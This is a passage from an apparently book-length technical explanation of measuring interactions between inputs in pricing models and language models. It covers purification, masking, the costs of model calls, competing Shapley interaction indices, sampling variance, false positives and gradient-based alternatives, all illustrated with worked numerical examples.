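A young driver with an ordinary car has a frequency of 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.075 in table A and 0.05 × 1.8 × 0.833 = 0.075 in table B. A driver with both traits has a frequency of 0.126 in both tables. But a reader of table A would conclude that the combination carries a surcharge, while a reader of table B would conclude that risky customers receive a discount. Lengerich and colleagues show that the logical operations AND and OR are interchangeable in this way, because both are the same interaction with different single effects added.

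Their solution is to allow a pair surface to contain only what single curves cannot express. On the log scale, each row and column of the surface must average zero, with every cell weighted by how common it is. This is the functional ANOVA decomposition, and the researchers call the procedure that produces it purification. Purification subtracts each row's average from that row and adds it to the corresponding single curve, does the same for the columns, and repeats both steps until all the row and column averages are zero. Finally, it centres the single curves by moving their averages into the constant. None of these steps changes the model's predictions.

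The result depends on the weights. If all four cells of the example are equally common, the purified pair effect for a young driver with a powerful car is a quarter of log 1.2, a multiplier of 1.05. If one driver in ten is young and, independently, one car in ten is powerful, the effect is 81% of log 1.2, a multiplier of 1.16. Both figures are correct, because the pair effect is a deviation from what is typical for each factor, and the two populations have different typical customers.

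Masked runs involve the same choice. Masking to the reference customer gives table A, where the pair has the full multiplier of 1.2. Masking by averaging over the population gives the purified effects when the factors are independent, so the pair's multiplier from the 1,024 runs would be 1.16 in the second population.

Purification can make a large difference on real data. Lengerich and colleagues trained a tree model on Californian house prices, and the unpurified surface for latitude and longitude showed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this error, which was caused by the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco. Fitting the curves before the pairs, as the explainable boosting machine does, reduces the problem but does not remove it. In a model of deaths in intensive care, purification still noticeably changed the curve for one blood measurement that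 appeared in many interactions. Krúpová and colleagues mention the issue but do not address it in their study. Purification could therefore change the sizes of their single and pair effects, but not their predictions.

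## What changes when the model is a large language model?

If every word counts as an input, running every masked version of a 1,000-word prompt, as was possible for the ten-factor policy, would take about 10^301 model calls. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so no computer could store all the outputs that must be subtracted from one another to calculate the interactions. A list of only the pairs would have 499,500 entries and take almost six days to read at one per second.

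### The cost of a model call

One way to cut the work is to measure only small groups of words. Measuring the interaction of every pair with the rest of the prompt in place requires the model's output for the full prompt and for every version with one or two words masked. That makes 1 + 1,000 + 499,500 = 500,501 model calls. The table assumes that each call takes one second and costs a tenth of a cent.

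| Groups measured | Model calls | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to pairs | 500,501 | 5.8 days | $500 |
| up to triples | about 167 million | 5.3 years | $167,000 |
| up to groups of five | about 8.3 × 10^12 | 263,000 years | $8.3 billion |
| all groups | about 10^301 | about 3 × 10^293 years | about $10^298 |

The calls don't depend on one another, so 1,000 copies of the model could run them in parallel at the same total cost. The pairs would then take eight minutes and the triples two days, but groups of five would still take 263 years.

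One second per call is an assumption, but a real study came within a factor of about five. In *Investigating the Impact of Conceptual Metaphors on LLM-based NLI through Shapley Interactions*, Sengupta, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) asked language models whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. They divided the two sentences into at most nine phrases and added three pieces of background information, giving at most 12 inputs and 4,096 calls per pair. About 172 sentence pairs took roughly 40 hours on one graphics processor, which is 14 minutes per pair and at least 0.2 seconds per call. The texts were short, and the models had no more than seven billion parameters. At this speed, 30 inputs would take about seven years per pair. By comparison, the small model in Gao and Sun's test made about seven million predictions per second.

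### One explanation per prompt

An insurer can reuse its curve for age because age means the same thing in every policy. A word's effect depends on the words around it. In the film-review example, "fails" lowers the score by itself and raises it after "never". In a sentence about a car that fails to start, it may have nothing to do with opinion. No single curve could describe the word's effect, so the 500,501 calls for the pairs must be repeated for each prompt.

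An explanation of one model may not apply to another either. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) compares the interactions that two language models use to predict the same word from the same prompt. For each predicted word, the models shared between 2 and 22 interactions, and between 58 and 78 were not shared. The unshared interactions were more often high-order than the shared ones.

Whole-model explanations are still possible when every prompt contains the same parts. The background information in the metaphor study is an example. For "The news inflamed your temper", it consists of the metaphor's source domain (fire), its target domain (emotions) and a short explanation in plain words. Because these three parts recur in every prompt, Sengupta and colleagues could use the model's F1 score across the whole dataset, an accuracy measure between 0 and 1, as the value function. Mistral-7B,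 a small open model, scored 0.632 with the two sentences alone, 0.547 with the source domain added, 0.681 with the target domain and 0.643 with both. The interaction of the two domains is therefore

0.643 − 0.547 − 0.681 + 0.632 = +0.047.

This number describes the model's behaviour on the task, much as a pair surface describes a pricing model, but it does not explain the model's answer about any particular sentence.

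### Turning text into a number

When the output is text, researchers have to choose which number to explain. They usually choose the probability of the original answer, but some choices are narrower. *Can the Inference Logic of Large Language Models be Disentangled* (2023) explains only the next word. In its example, "he is a green hand in painting means that he is a", the right next word depends on "green hand" meaning a beginner. For the altered trolley problem, Kang and colleagues used the logit of the answer "true".

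Averaging over the tokens of a long answer can hide a large effect on one token. Suppose an answer has 50 tokens and only one, a name, depends on a particular sentence in the prompt. If masking that sentence lowers the name's log probability by 5, the average log probability of the answer's tokens falls by only 0.1. Someone who cares about the name should explain its probability rather than the average.

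As with the insurance multipliers, the size of an interaction depends on whether we measure it in probabilities or their logarithms. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.01 with no hints, 0.05 with either of two hints alone and 0.25 with both. Each hint multiplies the probability by five, so the interaction is zero on the log scale. On the probability scale it is 0.25 − 0.05 − 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.16, which is most of the 0.25 probability with both hints.

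### Masked prompts as unusual inputs

Masked prompts can be much stranger than the impossible drivers that masking creates in a pricing model. A 1,000-word prompt has 2^1,000 masked versions. Each word appears in exactly half of them, and about 95% of them keep between 469 and 531 words. Running the model on every version, if that were possible, would mostly show how it reacts to text with about half its words missing.

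*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) illustrates the difficulty with a version of BERT that classifies the sentiment of single words. Masking the only word always leaves the same input, a lone placeholder, which was not in the classifier's sentiment training data. Each word's effect is then the difference between the model's output for that word and its output for the placeholder, which may have little to do with sentiment. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires, for a faithful explanation, that the model's training included masked text, and argues that ordinary masking methods don't meet this requirement. BERT at least learned language by filling in masked words, whereas models that learned to predict the next word of complete texts had no training on masked text.

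This matters especially for interactions. A model may handle a sentence well with one word missing but badly with two missing. The difference would show up as an interaction between the two missing words, even if their meanings were unrelated.

The method of masking also affects the result. Deleting a word moves all later words forward and can change how the text divides into tokens. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many implementations therefore substitute a neutral token, and that scores are comparable only when the masking method is the same. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) leaves the text intact and blocks attention to the masked tokens. This avoids both problems but requires access to the model's internals, which commercial providers rarely give. The same paper masks at most 20% of the tokens, so its inputs stay fairly close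 to normal text. The pair measurements in the cost table stay even closer because they mask at most two words out of 1,000. Möbius coefficients instead start from a fully masked input.

### Why single scores are not enough for language

In language, one combination of inputs can reverse the answer, so 1,000 single scores may not be enough, even though they avoid the work of scoring combinations. Combinations mattered less in the French claim-frequency model, where adding pairs barely improved the predictions.

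Negation is the simplest case. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) tests Google's Gemma 3 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, on prompts such as a radiology report with the phrase "no evidence of pulmonary embolism" and a contract clause under which a supplier "shall not be liable". In both, one short word reverses the meaning of the phrase after it. Another prompt is a question about whether a recipe suits a vegan guest, and the recipe ends with honey butter. The honey butter is a problem only because of the word "vegan" at the other end of the prompt.

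Idioms are another case, because their meaning belongs to the whole phrase. *Faith-Shap* (2022) examines a film review whose writer was "completely blown away". Its interaction index gives the pair "blown" and "away" a score of 0.293 and "blown" alone 0.146, while "away" alone is not among the fifteen highest scores. Two other indices also rank this pair above all other pairs. A fourth method ranks punctuation first, so the choice of method matters even for an obvious idiom.

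The questions in the HotpotQA dataset require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. In one example with 128 sentences, human annotators had marked three as necessary for the answer, and Kang and colleagues found that these three formed the strongest interaction of order 3. If a model can answer only when all three facts are present, the single effects and pair interactions measured from the empty prompt are all zero, and the interaction among all three accounts for the model's entire change in output.

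Two documents can also contain the same fact. Masking only one of them then changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both a score of zero, but masking both removes the answer. Their interaction is negative because together they contribute less than the sum of what each contributes alone.

### Idioms and word distance

These are single examples. *Shapley Interactions for Complex Feature Attribution* (2023) was an early attempt to find a general pattern. *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024) and *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (Singhvi, Misra and colleagues, 2025) extended the work.

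They studied BERT and GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that predicts the next word, on sentences from English Wikipedia. For two tokens A and B, they computed

strength = ‖f(both kept) − f(A masked) − f(B masked) + f(both masked)‖ / ‖f(both kept)‖.

Here f is a list of outputs, one for each token in the vocabulary, and the double bars reduce a list to its overall size. The result therefore shows how strong an interaction is, but not whether it is positive or negative. In the 2025 version, sentences had at most 20 tokens. A 20-token sentence has about a million masked versions, so the researchers averaged over a random sample.

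In both models, two tokens interacted less strongly the further they were from each other and from the word the model was predicting. Singhvi and colleagues conclude that the models treat more distant text rather like an unordered bag of words. But "distant" here means a few tokens away within a sentence, so the finding may not extend to newer models that combine facts from different documents.

Researchers studied idioms using software that tags multiword expressions. Among pairs of tokens the same distance apart, those from the same expression interacted more than average. The effect was larger for true idioms such as "close call" than for common phrases such as "near miss", where each word keeps its usual meaning. This suggests that the interaction comes from meaning and not only from how often the words occur together.

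The three versions agree on distance but differ on idioms and sentence structure. In 2023 the idiom effect was stronger in GPT-2. In 2024 it was consistent in BERT but appeared in GPT-2 only at larger distances, and in 2025 it was consistent in both. The first two versions report that BERT's interactions follow sentence structure more closely than GPT-2's, while the 2025 version reports a consistent link only for GPT-2. That link is weak, with correlations between −0.05 and −0.09. The sentences went from 50 tokens in 2024 to 20 in 2025, which may have contributed to the change.

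Later studies have used larger models, though often with few inputs. Sengupta and colleagues found strong interactions between a metaphor and its stated source domain in two worked examples, such as between "a war" and "conflict/violence" in a sentence about a faculty meeting. They read this as a sign that the model interprets metaphors somewhat as people do. Two examples are weak evidence for that, and a simpler explanation is that "war" and "conflict" are related words.

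### Choosing larger units

Many of these studies stay affordable by using short texts or by scoring phrases and sentences instead of words. A larger unit is the first way to reduce n, and it requires no new mathematics. Suppose the 1,000-word prompt consists of five documents with two paragraphs each, and 50 sentences in total. At one second per call, the times are:

| Unit | n | Up to pairs | Up to triples | All groups |
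|---|---|---|---|---|
| word | 1,000 | 5.8 days | 5.3 years | about 3 × 10^293 years |
| sentence | 50 | 21 minutes | 5.8 hours | 36 million years |
| paragraph | 10 | 56 seconds | 3 minutes | 17 minutes |
| document | 5 | 16 seconds | 26 seconds | 32 seconds |

When the inputs are ten paragraphs, the procedure from the insurance model works again. The right unit depends on the question. Someone who wants to know which source an answer came from can use whole documents as inputs, while someone who suspects that the model overlooked a "not" needs to use individual words.

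### Five components of an agent

Developers often add blocks of instructions to a prompt so that a language model can work through a task in several steps. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, treated five such blocks as the inputs: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Liu tested all 32 combinations. For each, Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, answered 100 HotpotQA questions. The value function f was the average F1 score, which here measures how well the words of an answer match those of the correct one. Each value of f summarises 100 tasks of up to four steps, so even this small study required thousands of model calls.

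Tool use alone scored 0.284, higher than any other combination. All five components together scored 0.210. The exact Shapley values are +0.177 for tool use, +0.028 for reasoning, +0.004 for reflection, −0.016 for memory and −0.029 for planning. Adding reasoning to tool use lowered the score to 0.217, although reasoning's positive Shapley value would lead a developer to add it.

The scores for three of the components show why:

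| Components | F1 |
|---|---|
| none | 0.047 |
| tool use | 0.284 |
| reasoning | 0.099 |
| reflection | 0.050 |
| tool use and reasoning | 0.217 |
| tool use and reflection | 0.212 |
| reasoning and reflection | 0.054 |
| all three | 0.271 |

Tool use and reasoning have an interaction of 0.217 − 0.284 − 0.099 + 0.047 = −0.119, so they get in each other's way. The other two pairs are also negative, at −0.075 and −0.048. The interaction of all three is

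0.271 − 0.217 − 0.212 − 0.054 + 0.284 + 0.099 + 0.050 − 0.047 = +0.174,

or +0.175 before rounding. Reasoning and reflection each harm an agent with tools, but most of the harm disappears when both are present. Liu calls this the largest interaction in the data. The full set of scores, however, gives −0.177 for the group of four that also includes memory.

Such estimates are uncertain. Liu's 95% interval for the three-way effect runs from +0.004 to +0.352, and Liu presents it as exploratory. In the first run, the joint effect of reasoning and reflection with tool use present was 0.271 − 0.217 − 0.212 + 0.284 = +0.126. When some of the combinations were repeated with ten random seeds, the effect calculated from the averages was 0.220 − 0.215 − 0.193 + 0.233 = +0.045, about a third as much. The advantage of tool use alone over all five components was more robust, at 0.233 against 0.177.

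A sum of five single effects accounts for 91.6% of the variation in the 32 scores. Adding terms for the ten pairs raises this to 93.7% but worsens predictions for left-out combinations. Liu concludes that the components act mostly independently. But tool use alone accounts for about 86% of the variation, partly because its block also contains the instructions for submitting an answer. The developer mainly needs to know what to add to tool use, and the 91.6% figure is little help with that.

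The answer also depends on the task and the model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, tool use with reasoning and reflection scored 0.43, compared with 0.24 for all five components and 0.22 for tool use alone. On HotpotQA, adding reflection to tool use lowered the 8B model's score by 0.072 and raised the 70B version's score by the same amount, though Liu ran the larger model with only one seed.

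### The price of larger units

Larger units don't show the interactions inside them separately, but those interactions still affect the scores. The Möbius coefficient of a single unit is the sum of the coefficients of all word groups inside it. With the invented numbers for "never fails", the phrase as one unit gets −2 − 3 + 6 = +1. The coefficient for two units is the sum of the coefficients of all word groups that lie within them and include at least one word from each. The −0.119 for tool use and reasoning therefore combines all joint effects between two blocks of more than 300 characters each, and positive and negative effects may have cancelled.

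Liu's robustness tests suggest that details inside the units matter. Liu wrote the instructions in three versions with the same meaning. Tool use alone beat the full set in all three, but the rankings of the six combinations tested had correlations of only 0.14 to 0.49 between versions. The phrases responsible cannot be identified from the scores. In a preliminary test of planning and tool use, the best order of the blocks scored 62% higher than the worst. A value function f(S) cannot represent this difference because it depends only on which blocks are present.

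One remedy is to score large units first and then divide the important ones into smaller pieces, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues do for single-input scores. This can miss a unit whose internal effects cancel. If the interaction between "never" and "fails" had been +5 instead of +6, the phrase would have scored zero, and the method would not have divided it.

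## Why do methods for single inputs not carry over to combinations?

The exact Shapley value of a single word and the exact interactions between words both depend on the model's output for every masked version of the prompt. For a 1,000-word prompt, a few thousand calls to the model can be enough to estimate all 1,000 Shapley values usefully, but they provide little information about the 499,500 pairs. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) cites an early simulation in which estimates of single-input scores approached the exact values with far fewer than 2^n samples, where n is the number of inputs.

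### Sampling and reuse

The Shapley value is an average of an input's contributions, so we can estimate it from a random sample of them. The precision depends on the sample size and on how much the contributions vary, but not on how many there are. For the same reason, a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one. If the model's output lies between 0 and 1, each contribution lies between −1 and 1. The average of 100 random contributions then has a standard error of at most 0.1, whether the prompt has ten words or a thousand.

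Sampling avoids the 2^n calls, but every word still needs its own contributions. Adding the words one at a time in a random order takes 1,001 calls and yields one contribution for each word. A hundred such orders take about 100,000 calls. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) point out in *PolySHAP* that each call in a procedure of this kind helps to estimate at most two scores, here those of the word just added and the word added next.

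A better method uses every call to estimate every word's score. A word's Shapley value equals the weighted average output with the word kept minus the weighted average output with it masked. For example, if a masked version keeps 480 of the 1,000 words, its output enters the "kept" average for those 480 and the "masked" average for the other 520. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) analyse this technique, known as maximum sample reuse, in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*. Their formulas imply that about 1,500 calls are enough to estimate all 1,000 scores with standard errors of at most 0.1.

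### KernelSHAP as a regression

Reuse has a drawback, because the outputs in the two averages also differ for reasons that have nothing to do with the word in question. The other 999 words vary too. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Lundberg and Lee introduced KernelSHAP, which reduces this problem by estimating all the scores together. It fits a sum of single scores to the sampled outputs:

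f(S) ≈ φ₀ + Σ φᵢ, summed over the inputs i in S.

This is a linear regression with one unknown per input, plus a constant. Each masked version receives the weight

w(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)].

The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set. The method therefore treats these two cases as exact constraints: φ₀ must equal f(∅), and the scores must add up to f(all) − f(∅) (*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026). In practice, software can use a very large weight instead, such as a million (*Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*, 2024). Lundberg and Lee proved that a regression on all 2^n versions with these weights returns the exact Shapley values. Other weights lead to other scores (*Improving KernelSHAP*, 2020).

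The film-review example is small enough to check by hand. The invented outputs were +1 with neither word, −1 with only "never", −2 with only "fails" and +2 with both. The constraints set φ₀ = 1 and require the two scores to add up to 1. Within these constraints, the regression chooses the scores that bring 1 + φ(never) as close as possible to −1 and 1 + φ(fails) as close as possible to −2. The best fit is φ(never) = 1 and φ(fails) = 0, which are the Shapley values from before. The fitted sum predicts +2 for "never" alone and +1 for "fails" alone, both 3 too high. Each error is half of the interaction of 6, which a sum of single scores cannot represent.

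### From 1,000 unknowns to 500,500

One could add a term for every pair to the same regression. For 1,000 words, the 499,500 pairs would raise the number of unknown scores from 1,000 to 500,500. With fewer model calls than unknowns, infinitely many sets of scores fit the outputs equally well. According to a theorem cited by Fumagalli and colleagues, the number of samples such a regression needs to come close to the best possible fit grows in proportion to the number of unknowns, apart from a logarithmic factor. The theorem concerns the fit as a whole, so an individual pair score could still be far off.

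The time needed to solve the regression also grows at least with the cube of the number of unknowns, so including pairs takes about 125 million times as much work. A table with a row and a column for each unknown would have 250 billion entries and fill about two terabytes. KernelSHAP-IQ, a 2024 extension of KernelSHAP to interactions, has these problems. Thies and colleagues describe it as accurate but say that it needs impractically many model calls to fit many higher-order terms.

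Random orders are no better. For every pair, we have to measure the interaction just before the earlier of the two words is added, which requires the outputs with neither word, with each word alone and with both. Many of these outputs serve several pairs, but a single order of 1,000 words still takes 500,501 calls, compared with 1,001 for the single scores, and a reliable average needs many orders.

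*Faith-Shap* reports how many model calls three interaction methods needed before the average squared error of their pair scores fell below 0.001. On film review excerpts of 15 words, which have 105 pairs, a regression needed 887 calls, while two methods based on random orders needed 2,781 and 3,960. On a bank's marketing data with 17 inputs, the figures were 894, 7,368 and 10,422. The three methods also estimate different quantities, so these gaps don't reflect efficiency alone. The regression for the reviews had 121 unknowns including the constant, so it used about seven calls per unknown. If that ratio held for 1,000 words, scoring the pairs would take about 3.7 million calls.

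### Three rules for scoring groups

The four conditions that single out the Shapley value have natural counterparts for groups of inputs, but many interaction indices satisfy those counterparts. Researchers therefore have to add another requirement, and different choices give different scores for the same model.

All three of the indices below start from the interaction of a group S in a context T, where T is the set of other inputs kept during the measurement:

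Δ_S(T) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |W|) · f(T with W added), summed over all subsets W of S.

This gave +6 for "never" and "fails" in the context of the other four words. With an empty context, it is the Möbius coefficient F(S).

The **Shapley interaction index** averages Δ_S(T) over contexts. It treats the group S as a single unit, places it in a random order with the remaining inputs, and measures the interaction in the context of the inputs that come before it. The score of S, in terms of Möbius coefficients, is the sum of F(T) / (|T| − |S| + 1) over all groups T that contain S. The index sets no maximum group size. A strong effect of five inputs therefore appears in that group's score and partly in the scores of all its subgroups, so the scores do not add up to the total change in output.

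The **Shapley–Taylor index** requires a cap k and does add up. Groups smaller than k receive only their Möbius coefficient. Groups of exactly k inputs receive their own coefficient plus a share of the effect of every larger group that contains them. The index splits the effect F(T) of each larger group T equally among its subgroups of size k, so each receives F(T) / C(|T|, k). The index is named after the Taylor series in calculus, where the lower terms describe a function near its starting point and a remainder accounts for everything else.

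**Faith-Shap** also requires a cap on group size and defines the scores as the best approximation to f. It adds terms for groups up to the cap to the KernelSHAP regression, keeping the same weights and two exact constraints. Effects of groups larger than the cap go to whichever smaller groups, including single inputs, bring the fitted function closest to f. With a cap of one, both Faith-Shap and Shapley–Taylor reduce to the ordinary Shapley value.

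A simple test case has three inputs, A, B and C, and its output is 1 when all three are present and 0 otherwise. The same pattern arises when a question needs facts from three documents. The only nonzero Möbius coefficient is F(ABC) = 1. The table gives the scores when an explanation lists only single inputs and pairs.

| Index | Each single input | Each pair | Sum of these scores |
|---|---|---|---|
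| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/2 |
| Shapley–Taylor, cap 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap, cap 2 | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

The interaction between A and B is 0 when C is masked and 1 when C is kept. The Shapley interaction index weights both cases equally, which gives 1/2. Shapley–Taylor instead weights the case where C is kept by the probability that C comes before both A and B in a random order, which gives 1/3.

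For Faith-Shap, let a be the score of each single input and b the score of each pair. The scores must add up to 1, so 3a + 3b = 1. The fitted function predicts a when one input is present and 2a + b when two are, while the true output is 0 in both cases. The six combinations of one or two inputs have equal weight. With b = 1/3 − a, the total squared error is proportional to a² + (a + 1/3)², which is smallest when a = −1/6 and b = 1/2. The predictions are then −1/6 for one input and +1/6 for two. Shapley–Taylor predicts 0 for one input, which is correct, but 1/3 for two, and its total squared error is twice that of Faith-Shap.

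No input in this example ever lowers the output, so a reader could easily misread the −1/6. It is a correction for pair scores that are too high when only two inputs are present. Something similar happens with the Shapley interaction index. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* considers making its scores add up by subtracting half of each pair score from the Shapley values of both members, and here this leaves 1/3 − 1/4 − 1/4 = −1/6. (The paper prints a reduction twice as large as its own formula implies in an equivalent example.)

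Raising the cap to three solves the problem for Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap, since both then give the triple a score of 1 and everything else 0. But someone who doesn't know in advance how many inputs the effect involves cannot choose the right cap. If the output required ten inputs instead of three and the cap were still two, one strong effect would look like 45 weak ones, with each pair receiving 0.11 from the Shapley interaction index, 0.055 from Faith-Shap and 0.022 from Shapley–Taylor.

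The indices can also lead to opposite conclusions about a model. Suppose the output is 1 when at least two of A, B and C are present. Shapley–Taylor with a cap of two gives each pair 1/3 and each single input 0, so the output seems to come entirely from interactions. Faith-Shap gives each single input 1/3 and each pair 0, so there seem to be no interactions at all. The Shapley interaction index gives the same scores as Faith-Shap for single inputs and pairs, but also gives the triple a score of −2.

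*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* argues that the majority case favors its method because a majority is all about interaction. *Faith-Shap* gives a counterexample in which eleven people work on a task. The task needs at least two people, each person adds 1 to the result, and each pair loses 0.1 on average through friction. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the 1 and −0.1 built into the example. Shapley–Taylor gives each person 0, because one person alone achieves nothing, and each pair +0.1, so friction appears as a benefit. There is good reason to prefer Faith-Shap for predicting the output of other masked versions, but Shapley–Taylor is more suitable if scores below the cap should describe only what a group does by itself.

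### Noise in alternating sums

Even a single interaction is harder to measure than a single effect. The effect of one input in a given context is the difference between two outputs. An interaction among k inputs combines 2^k outputs, half of them added and half subtracted. If each output has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the variances add whether the outputs are added or subtracted, so the interaction's error has a standard deviation of √(2^k) · σ. This is 1.4σ for a single effect, 2σ for a pair, 2.8σ for a triple, 5.7σ for a group of five and 32σ for a group of ten.

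Such errors arise when a language model generates words partly at random, or when each output is an average over a limited number of test questions, as in Liu's experiment with agent components. The three-way effect in that experiment combines eight scores, and independent standard errors of about 0.03 in each would be enough to produce the wide interval that Liu reports. A deterministic model has no random error, but masking can still distort its outputs. If every output may be off by up to ε, an interaction of order k may be off by up to 2^k · ε.

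Real interactions may shrink as the order rises, so noise matters more. In the invented pricing model with ten multipliers of 1.2, the interactions on the frequency scale were 0.002 for a pair and 0.0004 for a triple. If masking with values from other customers leaves a standard error of 0.0002 in each output, the pair interaction is five times its standard error, but the triple interaction is smaller than its standard error. Measuring the triple as reliably as the pair would require about 50 times as many customers in each average.

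### How the variance grows with the number of inputs

An interaction index also has to average over contexts. SHAP-IQ, a method from 2023, extends maximum sample reuse from single inputs to groups, so that each model call contributes to the score of every group. Thies and colleagues prove a bound on its variance for the Shapley interaction index. They assume that the sampling procedure first draws the number of inputs to keep, with all numbers from 0 to n equally likely, and then draws a random set of that size. With m model calls and outputs between −M and M, the variance is at most of the order of

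- M² · log n / m for single inputs,
- M² · n^(k−1) / m for groups of order k, with k of two or more.

For 1,000 inputs, log n is about 7, while n^(k−1) is 1,000 for pairs and a million for triples. These expressions leave out constant factors, but the proof contains an exact formula for the factor that multiplies M²/m. The next table uses that formula with n = 1,000 and M = 1. The last column shows how many calls are enough to guarantee a standard error of at most 0.1 for every score of that order.

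| Scores | Growth with n | Factor at n = 1,000 | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| single inputs | log n | 15 | 1,500 |
| pairs | n | 2,030 | 203,000 |
| triples | n² | 507,000 | 51 million |

The growth comes from a few rare but important masked versions. The Shapley interaction index gives equal weight to every size of context. For a pair, the single context with all 998 other words has a weight of 1/999, as much as all contexts of 500 words together. Measuring the interaction in that context requires, among other outputs, the output with exactly these two words masked. A random version that masks two words has a one in 499,500 chance of masking the right two. When it does, SHAP-IQ multiplies the output by about 500,000 to compensate for the versions that mask other pairs. For a single word, a random version that masks one word has a one in 1,000 chance of masking the right one, and the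 multiplier is about 1,000.

Thies and colleagues also show that no better bound is possible for this estimator without further assumptions about f. Their example is a model that returns 1 for every masked version. It has no interactions, but SHAP-IQ multiplies each output by a large positive or negative number and relies on these products to cancel. Subtracting the constant first would remove all the noise. More generally, one can subtract an approximation of f and estimate only what remains, which is the idea behind ProxySHAP, the method proposed in the same paper.

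The bound therefore applies only to one estimator, one index and one way of sampling. Thies and colleagues derive a different bound for sampling that concentrates on a single chosen group, with a factor of 4^k, which does not depend on n. For one pair, the bound is 16 / m, so a standard error of 0.1 takes 1,600 calls. Doing this separately for all 499,500 pairs would take about 800 million calls, so sharing calls among the pairs still requires far fewer.

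Using the Banzhaf interaction index can also lower the variance. It gives equal weight to every individual context rather than to every context size. Under the same sampling, its factor grows only with the square root of n for any fixed order. At n = 1,000, it is about 290 for pairs and 1,140 for triples. The drawback is that the index mostly describes how the model responds to text with about half its words missing, since most masked versions of a long prompt are missing about that many.

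### False positives among half a million pairs

Suppose that a test for interactions wrongly flags 1% of the pairs that don't interact. In an insurance model with 45 pairs, it would produce about one false alarm for every two models tested. With 1,000 words, there are 499,500 pairs, and the test would produce about 5,000 false alarms. Even if 100 pairs really interact and the test finds all of them, about 98% of the flagged pairs would be false alarms. Testing all triples at the same error rate would produce about 1.7 million false alarms, compared with about ten from testing the words individually.

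Ranking the pairs and keeping only the strongest does not avoid the problem. If all 499,500 scores were normally distributed noise, the largest would typically be almost five standard errors from zero. With a standard error of 0.1, the top-ranked pair would appear to have an interaction of nearly 0.5, in a model whose output only ranges from 0 to 1.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but requires more model calls. If errors are normal, a threshold of about 2.6 standard errors gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. Reducing the expected number of false alarms to one among all pairs requires a threshold of about 4.75. To detect an interaction of the same size, the standard error must then be about half as large, which takes 3.4 times as many model calls. This increase is small compared with the factor of 135 between single inputs and pairs in the variance table. But SHAP-IQ's errors may be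 far from normal because a few outputs have enormous multipliers, and extreme errors would then be more common than under a normal distribution.

### Using interactions to improve single scores

Interactions can be useful even to someone who wants only single scores. KernelSHAP fits a sum of single scores, which cannot fully capture an interaction, and in a small sample the interaction can distort those scores. If, by chance, most of the sampled versions that keep "never" also keep "fails", the regression will assign some of their joint effect to "never".

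PolySHAP adds interaction terms to the regression to account for these joint effects, then converts the result back into single scores. Each input gets its own fitted score plus an equal share of the score of every group it belongs to. In the A-B-C example, each input has a fitted score of −1/6 and belongs to two pairs that each score 1/2, so its final score is −1/6 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/3, the correct Shapley value. With all pairs or all triples included, the fitted scores equal those of Faith-Shap, but PolySHAP also allows any selection of groups.

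Fumagalli and colleagues tested the method on 15 explanation tasks with between 8 and 101 inputs, using tables of data, images, synthetic functions and 14-word film-review excerpts. With ordinary random sampling, adding interaction terms made the estimated Shapley values more accurate, and triples helped more than pairs when there were enough calls to fit them. Adding even half of the possible pairs clearly improved the estimates.

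The researchers also explain why paired sampling, a common technique, works so well. For each set S, it runs the model once with S and once with the opposite set, which keeps exactly the inputs that S masks. They prove that KernelSHAP with paired sampling returns the same scores for single inputs as PolySHAP with all pairs, provided there are enough samples to fit the pairs. KernelSHAP never fits a pair and can start from n + 1 calls.

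The film-review example shows how this is possible. The output with both words minus the output with neither is 2 − 1 = +1, which must equal the sum of the two single scores. The output with only "never" minus the output with only "fails" is −1 + 2 = +1, which must equal the score for "never" minus the score for "fails". The scores are therefore +1 for "never" and 0 for "fails", which are again the Shapley values. The interaction's contribution depends only on whether the two words are in the same state, both kept or both masked, or in different states. Switching both words between kept and masked doesn't change this, and the two outputs in each subtraction differ by exactly that switch, so the contribution cancels.

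Paired sampling thus removes the influence of pairs on the single scores without revealing which pairs interact. To improve on it, PolySHAP has to include triples. Including them gave the best results on several tasks with up to 30 inputs, but the gains were modest for tasks with 60 or more. Sixty inputs form 34,220 triples, and the experiments used at most 20,000 model calls, so the regression could include only a small part of the triples.

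### What gradients offer

Someone with access to a model's internals can use derivatives instead of many masked runs. One backward pass through a neural network computes how the output responds to a small change in each input. The pass covers all inputs at once and takes a few times as long as a normal run. Integrated Gradients, a widely used single-input method, averages these derivatives along a path from a neutral input to the actual one. Integrated Hessians extends this to pairs with second derivatives, which measure how the effect of one input changes as another input changes.

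For text, researchers can move each word's internal representation gradually from a neutral value to its real one. A further pass through the model then gives the second derivatives of one word with all the others. For a 1,000-word prompt, 1,000 of these passes cover all 499,500 pairs at one point on the path, far fewer than the 500,501 model calls needed to mask every pair. But the result describes partly present words, which no real prompt contains, and it may differ from the effect of masking them. Networks built from straight-line segments also have second derivatives of zero almost everywhere, so researchers have to smooth these networks first.

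The advantage shrinks at higher orders. Third derivatives require roughly one pass for each pair of words, or about half a million passes at every point on the path, and fourth derivatives require one pass for each triple. The output still contains one number per group, so even if the computation took no time, there would be 166 million triples to store and sort.

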